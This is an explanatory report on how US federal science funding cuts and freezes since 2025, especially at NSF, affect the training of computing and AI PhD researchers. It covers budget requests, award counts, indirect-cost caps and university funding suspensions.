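# Cuts to US federal science funding since 2025 and the supply of AI researchers

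## How federal money trains AI researchers in US universities

Federal agencies fund more than half of the research at US universities, and the same grants pay many of the PhD students who do it. Since January 2025 the government has ended grants early, suspended payments to particular universities, and tried to cap what it contributes to universities' overheads. It has also made far fewer new awards through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of non-medical basic research at universities. NSF supports more computing PhD students than all other federal agencies combined, so the cuts reach the departments that train AI researchers.

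Most people who finish that training leave the university. Industry hired 61.4% of the new computing PhDs of 2025 whose jobs were known, according to *Doctoral Programs*, part of the Computing Research Association's (CRA) annual Taulbee Survey of computing departments. Some of these graduates join frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

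People disagree about whether the cuts will shrink the supply of people and ideas that frontier labs need. Some think the cuts barely affect frontier AI because companies pay for it. Others think they erode the training and basic research that those companies rely on. A third view is that other federal and private money replaces what the government cut. The effect on AI also depends on timing. Frontier timelines are estimates of when AI will reach given high levels of capability, such as replacing the best human AI researchers. A computing PhD takes five to six years, so if AI can replace researchers sooner than that, a shortage of graduates will do little to slow AI, though it may still affect universities.

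### From budget request to stipend

Each year the President requests a budget for every agency from Congress, which can set a different amount, called the appropriation. Budgets cover a fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. For FY2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 56.9% less than the $9.06 billion of the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). A Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion and a House committee $7.0 billion. Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion, according to figures in *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. The administration then requested a similar amount for FY2027, $3.96 billion, according to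 NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). So far, headlines about NSF losing more than half its budget refer to these requests, not to appropriations.

Congress funds NSF through a few large accounts, and neither committee's FY2026 bill divided the main research account among NSF's directorates. NSF's leadership therefore has wide discretion over how much goes to CISE, the directorate for computer and information science and engineering, which funds most of NSF's AI research. CISE had $989 million in FY2024. The FY2026 request would have cut it to $346 million while raising NSF's spending on AI by 3%, to $655 million. Both were possible because NSF counts AI spending across the whole agency, and CISE also funds a lot of computing outside AI. An administration can therefore protect AI spending and still cut the directorate on which computer science departments depend.

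The executive branch can also withhold money after Congress approves it. In March 2025 the President cancelled $234 million that Congress had approved as emergency spending for large NSF equipment and facilities, saying there was no emergency.

Appropriated money becomes a grant through an obligation, the legal commitment of a sum to a particular award. A professor proposes a project, NSF approves it, and the award goes to the professor's university. Grants usually run for several years, so it matters a good deal how the agency books them. Suppose a three-year grant costs $600,000. If NSF pays one year at a time, $600,000 of this year's budget starts three such grants. Under upfront funding, which takes all the years of a grant from one year's budget, the same money starts one. The appropriation has not changed, and two professors out of three go without. (Later budgets then carry fewer old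 commitments, so the squeeze is tightest in the first years after a switch.)

An agency can terminate or freeze an award after making it. Termination ends the award and withdraws the unspent money. A freeze suspends payments without formally ending the award, and the university has to decide whether to pay the salaries itself in the meantime.

A grant covers direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are the project's own expenses, such as a student's stipend, equipment or travel. Indirect costs are the project's share of what the university spends on buildings, administration and shared services. The university charges these as a percentage of direct costs, so at a 50% rate, $100 of direct costs brings in another $50.

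A professor with a grant can offer a PhD student a research assistantship, which covers the student's stipend and tuition in return for work on the project. The university sets the pay, according to *STEM*, an April 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO found a median of about $36,000 a year at 48 of the 50 universities that spend the most on research. Agencies set the pay only when students apply to them directly. The best-known example is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP), which pays $37,000 a year plus an education allowance of $12,000 to $16,000.

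The federal government spends relatively little on training researchers directly. In FY2024, federal agencies obligated $43.9 billion to universities for research and development and $2.1 billion for fellowships, traineeships and training grants, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office inside NSF. In 2021, 69% of federally supported full-time graduate researchers were paid from a grant to their university, according to a figure cited by GAO. The government therefore trains most of the researchers it supports as a by-product of funding research. An official who ends a grant on, for instance, the spread of misinformation may not be thinking about the students whose stipends it pays.

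### The agencies behind academic AI research

Four departments and agencies matter most for AI. NSF funds basic research across the sciences. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) funds work with military uses, much of it through its research agency DARPA. The Energy Department's Office of Science had $8.4 billion in FY2026, of which $1.1 billion went to its programme for advanced scientific computing, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund medical research, including AI for medicine.

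The *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, lists each agency's funding for AI research. The table below shows those amounts beside the number of computing PhD students for whom each agency was the main funder, from NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students*.

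| Agency | Core AI research, FY2024 ($ million) | Full-time computing PhD students, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 550 | 2,653 |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 682 | 794 |
| Energy Department, including its nuclear security agency | 352 | 157 |
| National Institutes of Health | 290 | 331 |
| All federal agencies | 2,237 | 4,645 |

The two columns measure different things. The money goes to companies and government laboratories as well as universities, and the students work on all of computing, not just AI. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, notes that "core" AI also leaves out work that agencies file under other headings, such as robotics and data analysis. Even so, NSF supports more than three times as many computing PhD students as Defense, even though Defense has the bigger AI budget. If money moved from NSF to Defense, the federal AI total would stay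 the same, but fewer people would probably be trained.

### Who pays for university research

US universities spent $117.7 billion on research in FY2024. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* gives the breakdown for all fields. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* gives the breakdown for computer and information sciences, leaving out only the smallest research spenders.

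| Source | All fields ($ billion) | Share | Computing ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 64.7 | 55% | 2,597 | 66% |
| Universities' own funds | 30.2 | 26% | 857 | 22% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 6.7 | 6% | 110 | 3% |
| Business | 6.4 | 5% | 188 | 5% |
| State and local government | 6.1 | 5% | 96 | 2% |
| Other | 3.7 | 3% | 108 | 3% |

University computing research depends more on federal money than the average field does, and business funds no larger a share of it than of research in other fields. Companies spend heavily on AI, but very little of that money passes through university research accounts. Electrical engineering, which includes a good deal of work on chips and robotics, depends even more on the federal government, which paid for 73% of the field's $4.4 billion in university research.

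Some of the $30.2 billion that universities themselves contribute to research can serve as a reserve. Their contribution includes start-up packages for new professors, bridge funding between grants and tuition help for students, according to *Universities Are the Second‑Largest Funders of Research*, which Agarwal wrote for the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities. But $7.1 billion of the total is indirect costs that no outside funder reimbursed. Universities cannot redirect that money to students because they have already spent it on keeping laboratories open.

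### Who pays computing PhD students

Federal agencies pay for two thirds of computing research, but they were the main source of support for only 22.5% of the 20,604 full-time computing doctoral students in 2024, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*. Universities were the main source for 61.2%, and 10.1% of students paid their own way. US companies, states and nonprofits together were the main source for 4.8%. NCSES does not report companies separately, but their share can be no higher than that.

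Teaching assistantships explain much of the gap. Research assistantships were the main source of support for 44.1% of these students, teaching assistantships for 25.7% and fellowships for 12.5%, according to NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*. In CRA's *Graduate Support*, universities paid for 99% of teaching assistants and 40% of research assistants from their own budgets in 2025. Outside funders, federal and otherwise, paid for the other 60% of research assistants.

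NSF was the main source of support for 2,653 of the 20,604 computing PhD students, or about one in eight. That share is a first upper bound on how many could have lost their main support as a direct result of NSF cuts.

The 22.5% bound understates dependence on federal money because it is a snapshot, and students move between kinds of support during their degrees. Among people who finished computing PhDs in 2024, 85.1% had held a research assistantship, 77.0% a teaching assistantship and 57.0% a fellowship or scholarship, according to NCSES. The share who live on federal money for at least part of their training must be well above 22.5%, although nobody seems to publish it. A student who loses a research assistantship partway through the degree can often move to teaching. The student then appears in the statistics as supported by the university, with no loss recorded, but has fewer hours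 for research.

The share of full-time computing doctoral students funded mainly by federal agencies was already falling before the cuts. In 2023 it was 23.7% (4,532 of 19,116), according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences master's and doctoral student demographics*. Over the next year, enrolment grew by 8% but the number of federally funded students grew by 2.5%. Any later fall in the share may therefore partly reflect this earlier trend rather than the cuts.

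### How long training takes

Computing PhD graduates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from starting graduate school, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Students who entered in autumn 2025 will therefore typically finish in 2031, and faster students will finish in 2030.

Cuts to doctoral admissions take years to reduce the number of graduates, so admissions are the better early measure of the effect of funding cuts. The US departments in CRA's 2025 survey had about 17,700 doctoral students and took in about 2,970 new ones. If they cut one year's intake by a fifth, total enrolment would fall by about 590 students, or 3%, which is easy to miss in a field that has been growing. The number of graduates would hardly change for five years, and then one graduating class would be about a fifth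 smaller. Computer science departments awarded a record number of doctorates in 2025, but mostly to people who had started around 2019 or 2020, so that record does not reflect the effect of the cuts on admissions.

Research spending also lags, because professors keep spending awards from earlier years. CRA's *Research Expenditures* reports that median research spending from outside sources rose 16.1% between 2024 and 2025 in 57 departments that CRA has followed since 2020, driven by the largest departments.

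Terminations and freezes are the exception to these long delays because they affect students who are already halfway through a degree. Some of those students may leave without finishing, which would lower the number of graduates well before 2030. In other sciences, terminations and freezes would also quickly reduce the number of postdocs, who are researchers on short contracts after a PhD. Computing has few postdocs to lose. According to GAO, federal agencies supported 457 postdocs in computing in 2023, compared with 11,863 in biology and biomedicine.

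## What happened to National Science Foundation grants in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 NSF ended more than a thousand grants early, and in both 2025 and 2026 it made far fewer new ones than usual. It ended few of its computing grants, but the number of new ones in the field fell sharply. Congress kept NSF's budget almost level throughout, so the losses came mainly from executive branch decisions about how to spend it.

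### The terminations of spring 2025

In April 2025 a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, arrived at NSF. Late that month NSF's leadership began screening grants for "alignment with agency priorities". On 30 April staff received an order to stop all funding actions until further notice, according to Scientific American's *National Science Foundation Halts Funding Indefinitely*. The order held up new awards and yearly instalments on existing grants.

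Messages from those weeks partly show how officials chose which grants to end. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes the messages, which were obtained by Democracy Forward, a legal group that often challenges the administration in court. Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate, appears to have worked partly from a list from the Florida governor's office. On 19 May he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants to terminate. A White House spokesperson told FedScoop that DOGE had given agencies guidance on carrying out the President's order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

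Choosing grants by topic would explain why some fields lost so much more than others. NSF's own published list included 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion by 21 May, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The STEM education directorate accounted for 839 of those grants and $888 million. The directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences lost 320 grants worth $91 million.

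A coalition of organisations representing scientists sued over the terminations, but in September 2025 a judge declined to issue a preliminary injunction halting them. By then, more than 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion had been terminated, according to The Guardian (2025).

Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks disruptions to federal grants, has much lower numbers. The directorate figures in its *NSF Summary* add up to 1,043 grants and $616 million. Reinstatements could explain some of the gap. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the government cut or froze over $3 billion of NSF and NIH grants in 2025, and about $1.4 billion of that was still cut or frozen at the start of 2026. Some of the gap could also come from how the money is counted. If a $600,000 grant has already paid out $400,000, its termination could be counted as $600,000 or as the $200,000 actually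 withdrawn.

The gap is probably not mainly due to how each source counts money. Terminated social science grants average about $284,000 on NSF's list and $292,000 in Grant Witness's figures, and these averages would be unlikely to be this close if one source used face value and the other used the money left. Most of the gap comes from STEM education, where Grant Witness counts 417 grants and NSF counts 839. Some of the missing grants may have been reinstated. The Grant Witness summary is also undated, so it may predate NSF's last terminations.

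Computing lost little to grant terminations. Grant Witness counts 85 terminated grants, worth $45 million, in CISE, NSF's computing directorate. Even if the true figure were twice that, it would be less than a tenth of CISE's $989 million FY2024 budget.

### How new awards fell while spending held steady

NSF made about 8,650 new awards in FY2025, the fewest since 1985. It had averaged about 11,380 a year from FY2021 to FY2024, according to Grant Witness data in Agarwal (2026), *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*. The share of proposals that NSF funds fell from 26% in FY2024 to 19%, which Widder (2026) gives as the current rate in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*. NSF still spent essentially all of the $8.2 billion it had for FY2025, according to Noam Ross of Grant Witness in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026).

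Upfront funding can produce this combination. Suppose an agency has $12 million a year, and each of its grants runs for three years at $200,000 a year. If it pays year by year, it can support 60 grants at a time and start 20 new ones each year. Then one year it pays two of its new grants in full at the start.

| | Usual year | Year of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments on 40 older grants | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
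| New grants paid year by year | 20, costing $4.0 million | 14, costing $2.8 million |
| New grants paid in full | none | 2, costing $1.2 million |
| Total spending | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| New grants | 20 | 16 |
| Success rate if 80 professors apply | 25% | 20% |

Paying just two grants in full cuts the number of new grants by a fifth, even though total spending does not change.

The agency could get the same result by paying early for the later years of existing grants. If it spent $800,000 on next year's instalments for four older grants, it would have $3.2 million left for new ones, enough for 16. Ross says NSF did this in FY2025, "forward-funding grants already in the pipeline rather than awarding new ones". When an agency with a steady budget pays year by year, the full multi-year budgets of its new grants add up to about what it spends in a year. In the example, that total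 is $12 million for 20 grants of $600,000 each, and it falls to $9.6 million when the agency awards only 16. At NSF in FY2025, the full budgets of new awards came to about $6 billion, over a quarter less than the year before and well short of the $8.2 billion it spent.

The early payments that caused that gap may have been much smaller than the gap. In the example, the agency pays $800,000 early and gives up four grants that would have been worth $2.4 million over their lives.

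Professors whose grants are paid upfront do not have to worry about next year's budget. An NSF spokesperson told Physics Today that longer, larger awards reduce the administrative burden on researchers (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, 2026). An administration that wants to cut NSF by more than half has another reason to pay upfront, because an agency with few old commitments can get by on a smaller budget. The professors who get no grant as a result are worse off, and so are the students they would have hired.

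At first, upfront funding reduces the number of running grants by less than it reduces the number of new ones. In the example, 56 grants are running after the change instead of 60, a drop of 7%. The effect is also temporary, because in the second year the agency owes less on older grants and can start about 21 new ones, even if it still pays for one in eight of them upfront. If upfront funding were the whole explanation, NSF's new awards should have started to recover in FY2026, unless NSF kept increasing the share of grants it paid for upfront.

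### A nearly level budget and far fewer awards in FY2026

New awards fell again, even though Congress had rejected the 57% cut that the administration requested for FY2026. The request would have cut the main research account by 58% and the STEM education account by 75%, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2026, Congress approved $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. The main research account got $7,176.5 million, the same as in FY2024, according to an article in *IMHO* by Widder (2026), a long-time advocate for NSF.

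NSF was slow to award that money. By 5 July, nine months into the fiscal year, it had made 2,179 new awards, compared with 3,744 by the same date in FY2025. Grant Witness (2026) reported that NSF stopped making any grants for a time in June. The table below combines Grant Witness's count of terminations with Agarwal's award counts for four of NSF's eight directorates.

| Directorate | Terminated grants | New awards by 5 July, FY2026 | Average by the same date, FY2021–24 | Change in new awards |
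|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (CISE) | 85 | 474 | 838 | −43% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 30 | 550 | 1,350 | −59% |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 266 | 38 | 357 | −89% |
| STEM education | 417 | 45 | 500 | −91% |
| All of NSF | 1,043 | 2,179 | 5,865 | −63% |

CISE, NSF's computing directorate, was 364 new awards behind its usual pace, over four times the number of grants it had lost to terminations. The difference was even larger in mathematics and physical sciences, which had lost 30 grants to terminations but was 800 new awards behind. Computing still did better than the rest of NSF. Its share of all new awards rose from 14% to 22%, perhaps because the administration counts AI as a priority.

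The July figures made the year look worse than it turned out. In June Ross had compared FY2026 to 1973, when NSF made only about 1,700 awards. NSF then made about 4,000 awards in ten weeks and reached 6,200 by 17 September, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). Grant Witness's co-founder Scott Delaney told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants for the year, so the final count on 30 September was probably close to 6,200, which is 28% below FY2025 and about 46% below the FY2021 to FY2024 average. CISE's 43% shortfall in July probably also shrank somewhat over the summer.

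FY2026 also differed from FY2025 in that spending fell. By 17 September NSF had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier. Upfront funding and NSF's preference for longer and larger awards cannot explain the drop, because neither lowers total spending.

NSF also says that a lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 affected the timing of its awards. That explanation fits the backlog in July better than the shortfall that remained in late September. NSF also has fewer people to process awards because it has lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to Widder. An official at one university told the Association of American Universities that proposals NSF had selected for funding were waiting an average of 395 days. The rest of the shortfall seems to come from money that NSF's leadership took back from the research directorates.

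### The money taken back from the directorates

In June 2026 NSF cut the budgets of hundreds of science programmes by up to 30%, months after Congress approved the money. The biology directorate alone lost $200 million, according to Eos, a magazine of earth and space science. In an internal memo, NSF told programme officers to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue and not to tell the professors concerned, Widder writes.

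At a hearing on 22 July, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked White House science adviser Michael Kratsios what had happened to the "nearly $1 billion" that NSF was taking back from its directorates, according to a letter from her office. Kratsios denied that anyone was redirecting NSF's funds, FedScoop reported. Lofgren and her colleagues suspect that the White House wants the money for its own research initiatives. If NSF did hold back about $1 billion, that would account for more than half of the $1.8 billion by which its spending trailed the previous year's.

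Widder compared NSF's FY2026 spending plan with FY2024 and found that the six traditional research directorates, including CISE, lost a combined $860 million, or 16%. The directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships (TIP), which funds work closer to commercial use, gained $283 million, or 46%. Most of the remaining money went to NSF's own running costs, polar research and Integrative Activities, a central budget line outside the research directorates. Widder's $860 million and Lofgren's "nearly $1 billion" probably describe much of the same money, only part of which went to TIP.

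Congress had tried to prevent a shift like this by directing NSF, in the report accompanying the FY2026 spending bill, not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its FY2024 level. The plan puts all six traditional directorates below that floor, which was about $940 million for CISE. Widder singles out cuts of 40% to social science, 27% to biology, 22% to geosciences and 17% to engineering. If those are the four largest, the cut to CISE was between 5% and 17%, which would leave it with between about $820 million and $940 million. That is far more than the $346 million the administration had requested, but it is still a cut in a year when the account that funds the directorates did not shrink.

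A budget cut of at most 17% cannot by itself account for the 43% fall in CISE's new awards. The rest must come from slow processing, larger grants, upfront funding or some mix. If the cause was mostly slow processing, many of the missing grants could still arrive late. If it was mostly larger grants and upfront funding, universities already have the money, but it is going to fewer research groups.

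Universities can plan around a late grant only if they know it is coming. Agarwal writes that NSF told one researcher it would fund two proposals in spring 2025. The grants never came, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member, who had helped supervise 10 to 12 undergraduates. Many universities had used their own money to cover gaps like this, but some told the association that this money was running out.

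The research directorates could still receive the withheld money, because NSF has two years to commit each appropriation and so has until September 2027 for FY2026 money. The two-year window also makes it harder to show impoundment, which is when the executive branch withholds money that Congress has appropriated, because NSF could say that it is merely late. But Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that NSF has traditionally committed its money within the first year, and carrying over so much would break with that practice.

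### The FY2027 request and the new Congress

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $3.96 billion for NSF in FY2027, a request that would cut CISE by 63% from its FY2025 level, according to *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026). NSF would make 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in FY2025, and the average grant would be 14% larger. All competitive awards, which also include fellowships and cooperative agreements, would fall from 7,400 to 2,900. (Grant Witness reports 8,650 for FY2025, more than NSF's 7,400, because it counts award records, including some renewals and transfers between universities.) The success rate for proposals would drop to 7%, according to Widder.

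This time the request would cut AI research too. It again includes about $655 million for AI research across NSF, but Zhang reports that this is now a 32% cut, compared with a 3% increase a year earlier. Her percentage implies that NSF was already spending about $960 million on AI in the year she uses for comparison. Either NSF's AI research had grown a great deal, or NSF had started to count more of its existing research as AI, which would not pay for any more students.

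Congress seems unlikely to accept cuts on this scale. The House proposal for FY2027 would cut funding for several science agencies, but by far less than the administration wants, according to the American Institute of Physics budget tracker *FY2026 National Science Foundation*. In September 2026, Widder looked to the appropriations committees to act in December. He described them as NSF's most dependable supporters over the past twenty years, while its standing with the White House collapsed.

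FY2026 showed that a favorable appropriation guarantees little. After the Democrats won the House in November 2026, Lofgren, who is in line to chair the science committee, told FedScoop that she wants legislation that is "more prescriptive on how money is spent" (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, 2026). Her committee oversees NSF but does not set its budget, so the appropriations committees would have to write such limits into a spending bill. Congress put the 5% rule in an accompanying report, which generally does not bind an agency as firmly as the text of a law. Moving the rule into the law would make it harder for NSF to ignore, but getting NSF to issue grants faster would take a deadline for committing the money and enough staff to meet it.

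## Caps on indirect costs and frozen awards at particular universities

In 2025 the administration tried to cap its payments for universities' indirect costs, and it suspended grants at universities it accused of civil rights violations. Courts and Congress stopped the caps before any university's reimbursement rate changed. The suspensions cut off payments for between two weeks and nearly eight months, until a judge or a settlement restored most of the money.

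### How a university's rate works

Each university negotiates its indirect cost rate with the federal government, usually for several years. To calculate the rate, it divides the part of its building and administrative spending that supports research by its direct research costs. The rate then applies to the eligible direct costs of each federal grant, which exclude large equipment and student tuition. Some universities have rates of 60% or more, and the lowest rate any university may use is 15% (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*). The administration wanted to pay every university the 15% rate.

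The table shows what a 15% cap would do to a grant with $100,000 of eligible direct costs.

| Negotiated rate | Grant pays now | Grant pays under the cap | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $115,000 | $115,000 | none |
| 35% | $135,000 | $115,000 | 15% |
| 55% | $155,000 | $115,000 | 26% |
| 65% | $165,000 | $115,000 | 30% |

At a university with a 55% rate, the professor would still have $100,000 for the project, but the university would get $15,000 for overheads instead of $55,000. Overheads cover utilities and specialised laboratory equipment as well as buildings and administration (Bourque, Merrill and colleagues, 2026, *The NIH-Proposed 15 Percent Indirect Cost Rate Cap Is Out*).

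In computing, a grant may pay for a server while the university pays for the machine room, electricity and cooling. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year costs about $10,500 before cooling, which is about a fifth of $55,000 and more than two thirds of $15,000.

### The argument over a cap

NIH announced the first cap in February 2025. About $9 billion of the $35 billion it spent on research grants in FY2023 had gone to indirect costs, and the agency wanted more of the money to go directly to research. It also pointed out that private foundations pay much lower rates. The Gates Foundation pays universities at most 10%. Supporters of a cap also argue that generous rates let universities expand their administrations.

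If Congress kept the appropriation the same, a cap on indirect costs could let agencies fund more projects. The $155,000 that now covers $100,000 of direct costs at a 55% indirect rate would cover about $135,000 at 15%. Some of the additional direct funding would go to research assistantships, so a cap could increase the number of PhD students on grants, as long as universities found another way to pay for their laboratories.

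Universities reply that foundation rates are not comparable, because foundations often let them charge some items as direct costs that federal rules treat as indirect. Universities can also afford to subsidise foundation grants because foundations pay for far less of their research than the federal government does.

Since 1991 the government has capped the administrative part of a university's rate at 26%, so a university that exceeds the cap pays for the extra administrators itself. This weakens the complaint about administrators. The part that covers buildings has no cap, and a university that builds expensive laboratories can negotiate a higher rate, which a reform could reasonably address. But a university cannot quickly stop paying for existing buildings. If its rate suddenly fell to 15%, it would probably cut what it can cut quickly, such as bridge funding, start-up packages for new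 professors and PhD admissions.

### How the caps failed

The Energy Department, NSF and the Defense Department also announced 15% caps on indirect costs in spring 2025. States, universities and their associations sued, and courts blocked all three caps as well as the NIH's. Negotiated rates did not change in 2025, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026).

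The case against NIH's cap was the easiest to make because Congress had already blocked a similar one. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap and Congress rejected it, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. Since 2018 the health department's annual spending law has included a provision that protects the existing system. On 5 January 2026 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that NIH's cap violated both that provision and the department's own regulations, according to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed, and it dropped its appeals over the other three caps.

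NSF, Energy and Defense had no such provision in their spending laws, so challenges to their caps relied mostly on general rules for federal grants. For FY2026, Congress required all three agencies to apply negotiated rates as they did in FY2024 and barred them from spending money on changing those rates. The texts are in *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), compiled by APLU, an association of public universities. Under a separate defence law, the Defense Department can change its rates only after it has worked with universities on a model that lowers them and still covers legitimate costs.

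These protections are in the law itself, unlike the 5% limit on directorate cuts that NSF ignored. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the government-wide rules on indirect costs. Congress told OMB to leave the system alone, but only in a statement accompanying the law.

Negotiated rates still apply in late 2026. The administration included a 15% cap in its FY2027 budget request, but a House committee has approved two bills that would keep the current protection for NSF and the Department of Energy. Neither bill had reached the House floor by 10 August.

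### Two proposals to change the system

In 2025 the Joint Associations Group, a coalition of ten university and research associations, proposed the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model because it expected Congress to want some kind of reform. The model would replace the negotiated rate with two kinds of charge. Universities would itemise costs that they can trace to a project, such as its laboratory space, information services and regulatory compliance. They could also charge up to 15% of the total award for general costs such as human resources and procurement.

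Suppose a project has $100,000 of direct costs and $30,000 of itemised costs. If the university claims the full 15% for general costs, the award comes to about $153,000, almost the same as under a 55% rate. With $40,000 of itemised costs, it comes to about $165,000. FAIR would therefore show more clearly what overheads pay for, but would not necessarily reduce them. OMB has objected that it could increase payments to large organisations. Congress wrote that the model "merits further consideration" and kept the current system for FY2026.

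OMB made its own proposal in May 2026, in a draft rule on federal grants. It left the negotiation of rates unchanged, citing what Congress had written. But *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the rule would have agencies favour institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal", and that political appointees would make those decisions. A university could then keep its 60% rate but win fewer grants because of it.

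The draft would also stop grants from covering journal subscriptions, and researchers would usually need an agency's approval to charge publication fees to a grant. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three university associations, add that grants could pay for conference travel only if the agency had expressly approved it. That would be a particular nuisance in computing, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and PhD students travel to present it. The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026, according to *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026).

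### Frozen awards at named universities

The administration froze or cancelled grants at several universities, usually saying that they had failed to protect Jewish students or had discriminated by race. Four of them settled for a combined $406 million.

| University | Amount frozen or cancelled | Main stated ground | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Nearly $2.7 billion | Antisemitism | A judge restored the money in September 2025; the government appealed |
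| Cornell | About $1 billion, by the government's count | Civil rights violations | Settled in November 2025 for $60 million, half of it for agricultural research |
| Northwestern | $790 million | Antisemitism and other civil rights claims | Settled in November 2025 for $75 million |
| UCLA | $584 million | Antisemitism, race in admissions, transgender athletes | A judge restored most of the money in August and September 2025 |
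| Brown | $510 million | Antisemitism and diversity programmes | Settled in July 2025, with $50 million for workforce training over ten years |
| Columbia | About $400 million | Antisemitism | Settled in July 2025 for $221 million |
| Pennsylvania | $175 million | Transgender athletes | Agreed in July 2025 to change its policy on women's sports |

The government also suspended grants at Princeton and Duke. Much of the frozen money was for medical research, so these totals overstate the effect on computing. Universities also paid for the settlements with money that could have supported research during gaps between grants.

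Harvard went to court instead. In April 2025 it rejected the administration's demands to change its governance and policies, and the administration froze its funding. Agencies sent termination letters to its researchers in May. In September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation. *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026) reports that she found little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews.

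The government's appeal is mainly about whether Burroughs had the power to restore the money. In August 2025 the Supreme Court had let NIH go ahead with a large batch of terminations. Justice Barrett wrote in that case that federal district courts can hear challenges to an agency's policies, but that a challenge to the termination of a grant belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant, and a university might win there years after the students on the grant had left.

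District courts could strike down the caps on indirect costs partly because the caps were policies. Harvard's case is less clear-cut. A government lawyer told the First Circuit on 5 October 2026 that Harvard was really asking for payment under its contracts. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation for its speech, which only a district court can give. The three judges seemed sceptical of the government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Judge Sandra Lynch noted that there had been no investigation and no findings. Title VI, the civil rights law behind the antisemitism claims, requires both before the government can cut off funds. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

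### The UCLA suspensions

UCLA is the clearest example of what a freeze can do to computing research. On 30 July 2025, NSF wrote to the university that it was suspending a list of awards, accusing UCLA of racial discrimination in admissions and of failing to keep its research environment free of antisemitism. In a second letter two days later, it added a complaint about transgender women in women's sports. NSF did not explain in either letter what was wrong with any particular research project.

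NSF suspended 280 grants at UCLA, with $90 million still unspent, according to a count for Grant Witness (Shan 2025, *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*). Of these, 65 were computing grants, with a total value of $32.5 million. That is about three quarters of the number of computing grants NSF terminated nationwide. Of the 65, 23 came from the NSF division that funds much of its AI research.

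Before the freeze, UCLA had lost only seven NSF grants, most of which funded a centre for diversity in science. Cutting grants by topic had mostly spared computing, but the freeze suspended them because of the university's conduct, so a professor working on computer networks was as exposed as one working on diversity. NSF's lawyer told the court that the agency had exempted a few grants it considered critical to the public interest.

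The largest suspended grant was a $25 million award to UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, which brings mathematicians together with researchers from other fields, including machine learning. The grant had more than a year to run, but only $5 million of it was left. Losing that $5 million could still have stopped the institute's programmes.

UCLA itself did not sue, but researchers across the University of California had already sued in June over earlier terminations, and Judge Rita Lin had ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate those grants. Her order covered grants that an agency had ended by form letter without reasons specific to the grant. NSF argued that the order did not apply to UCLA because it had suspended the university's grants rather than terminated them. On 12 August, Lin rejected that argument as "a distinction without a difference" in *Order re National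 Science Foundation’s Suspension of Grants* (Northern District of California, 2025). The suspensions had no end date, and researchers could do nothing to lift them.

In September, Judge Lin extended the protection to grants from other agencies, which restored about $500 million more to UCLA researchers, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration’s grant suspensions* (2025). The administration had asked the university for about $1 billion to settle its claims.

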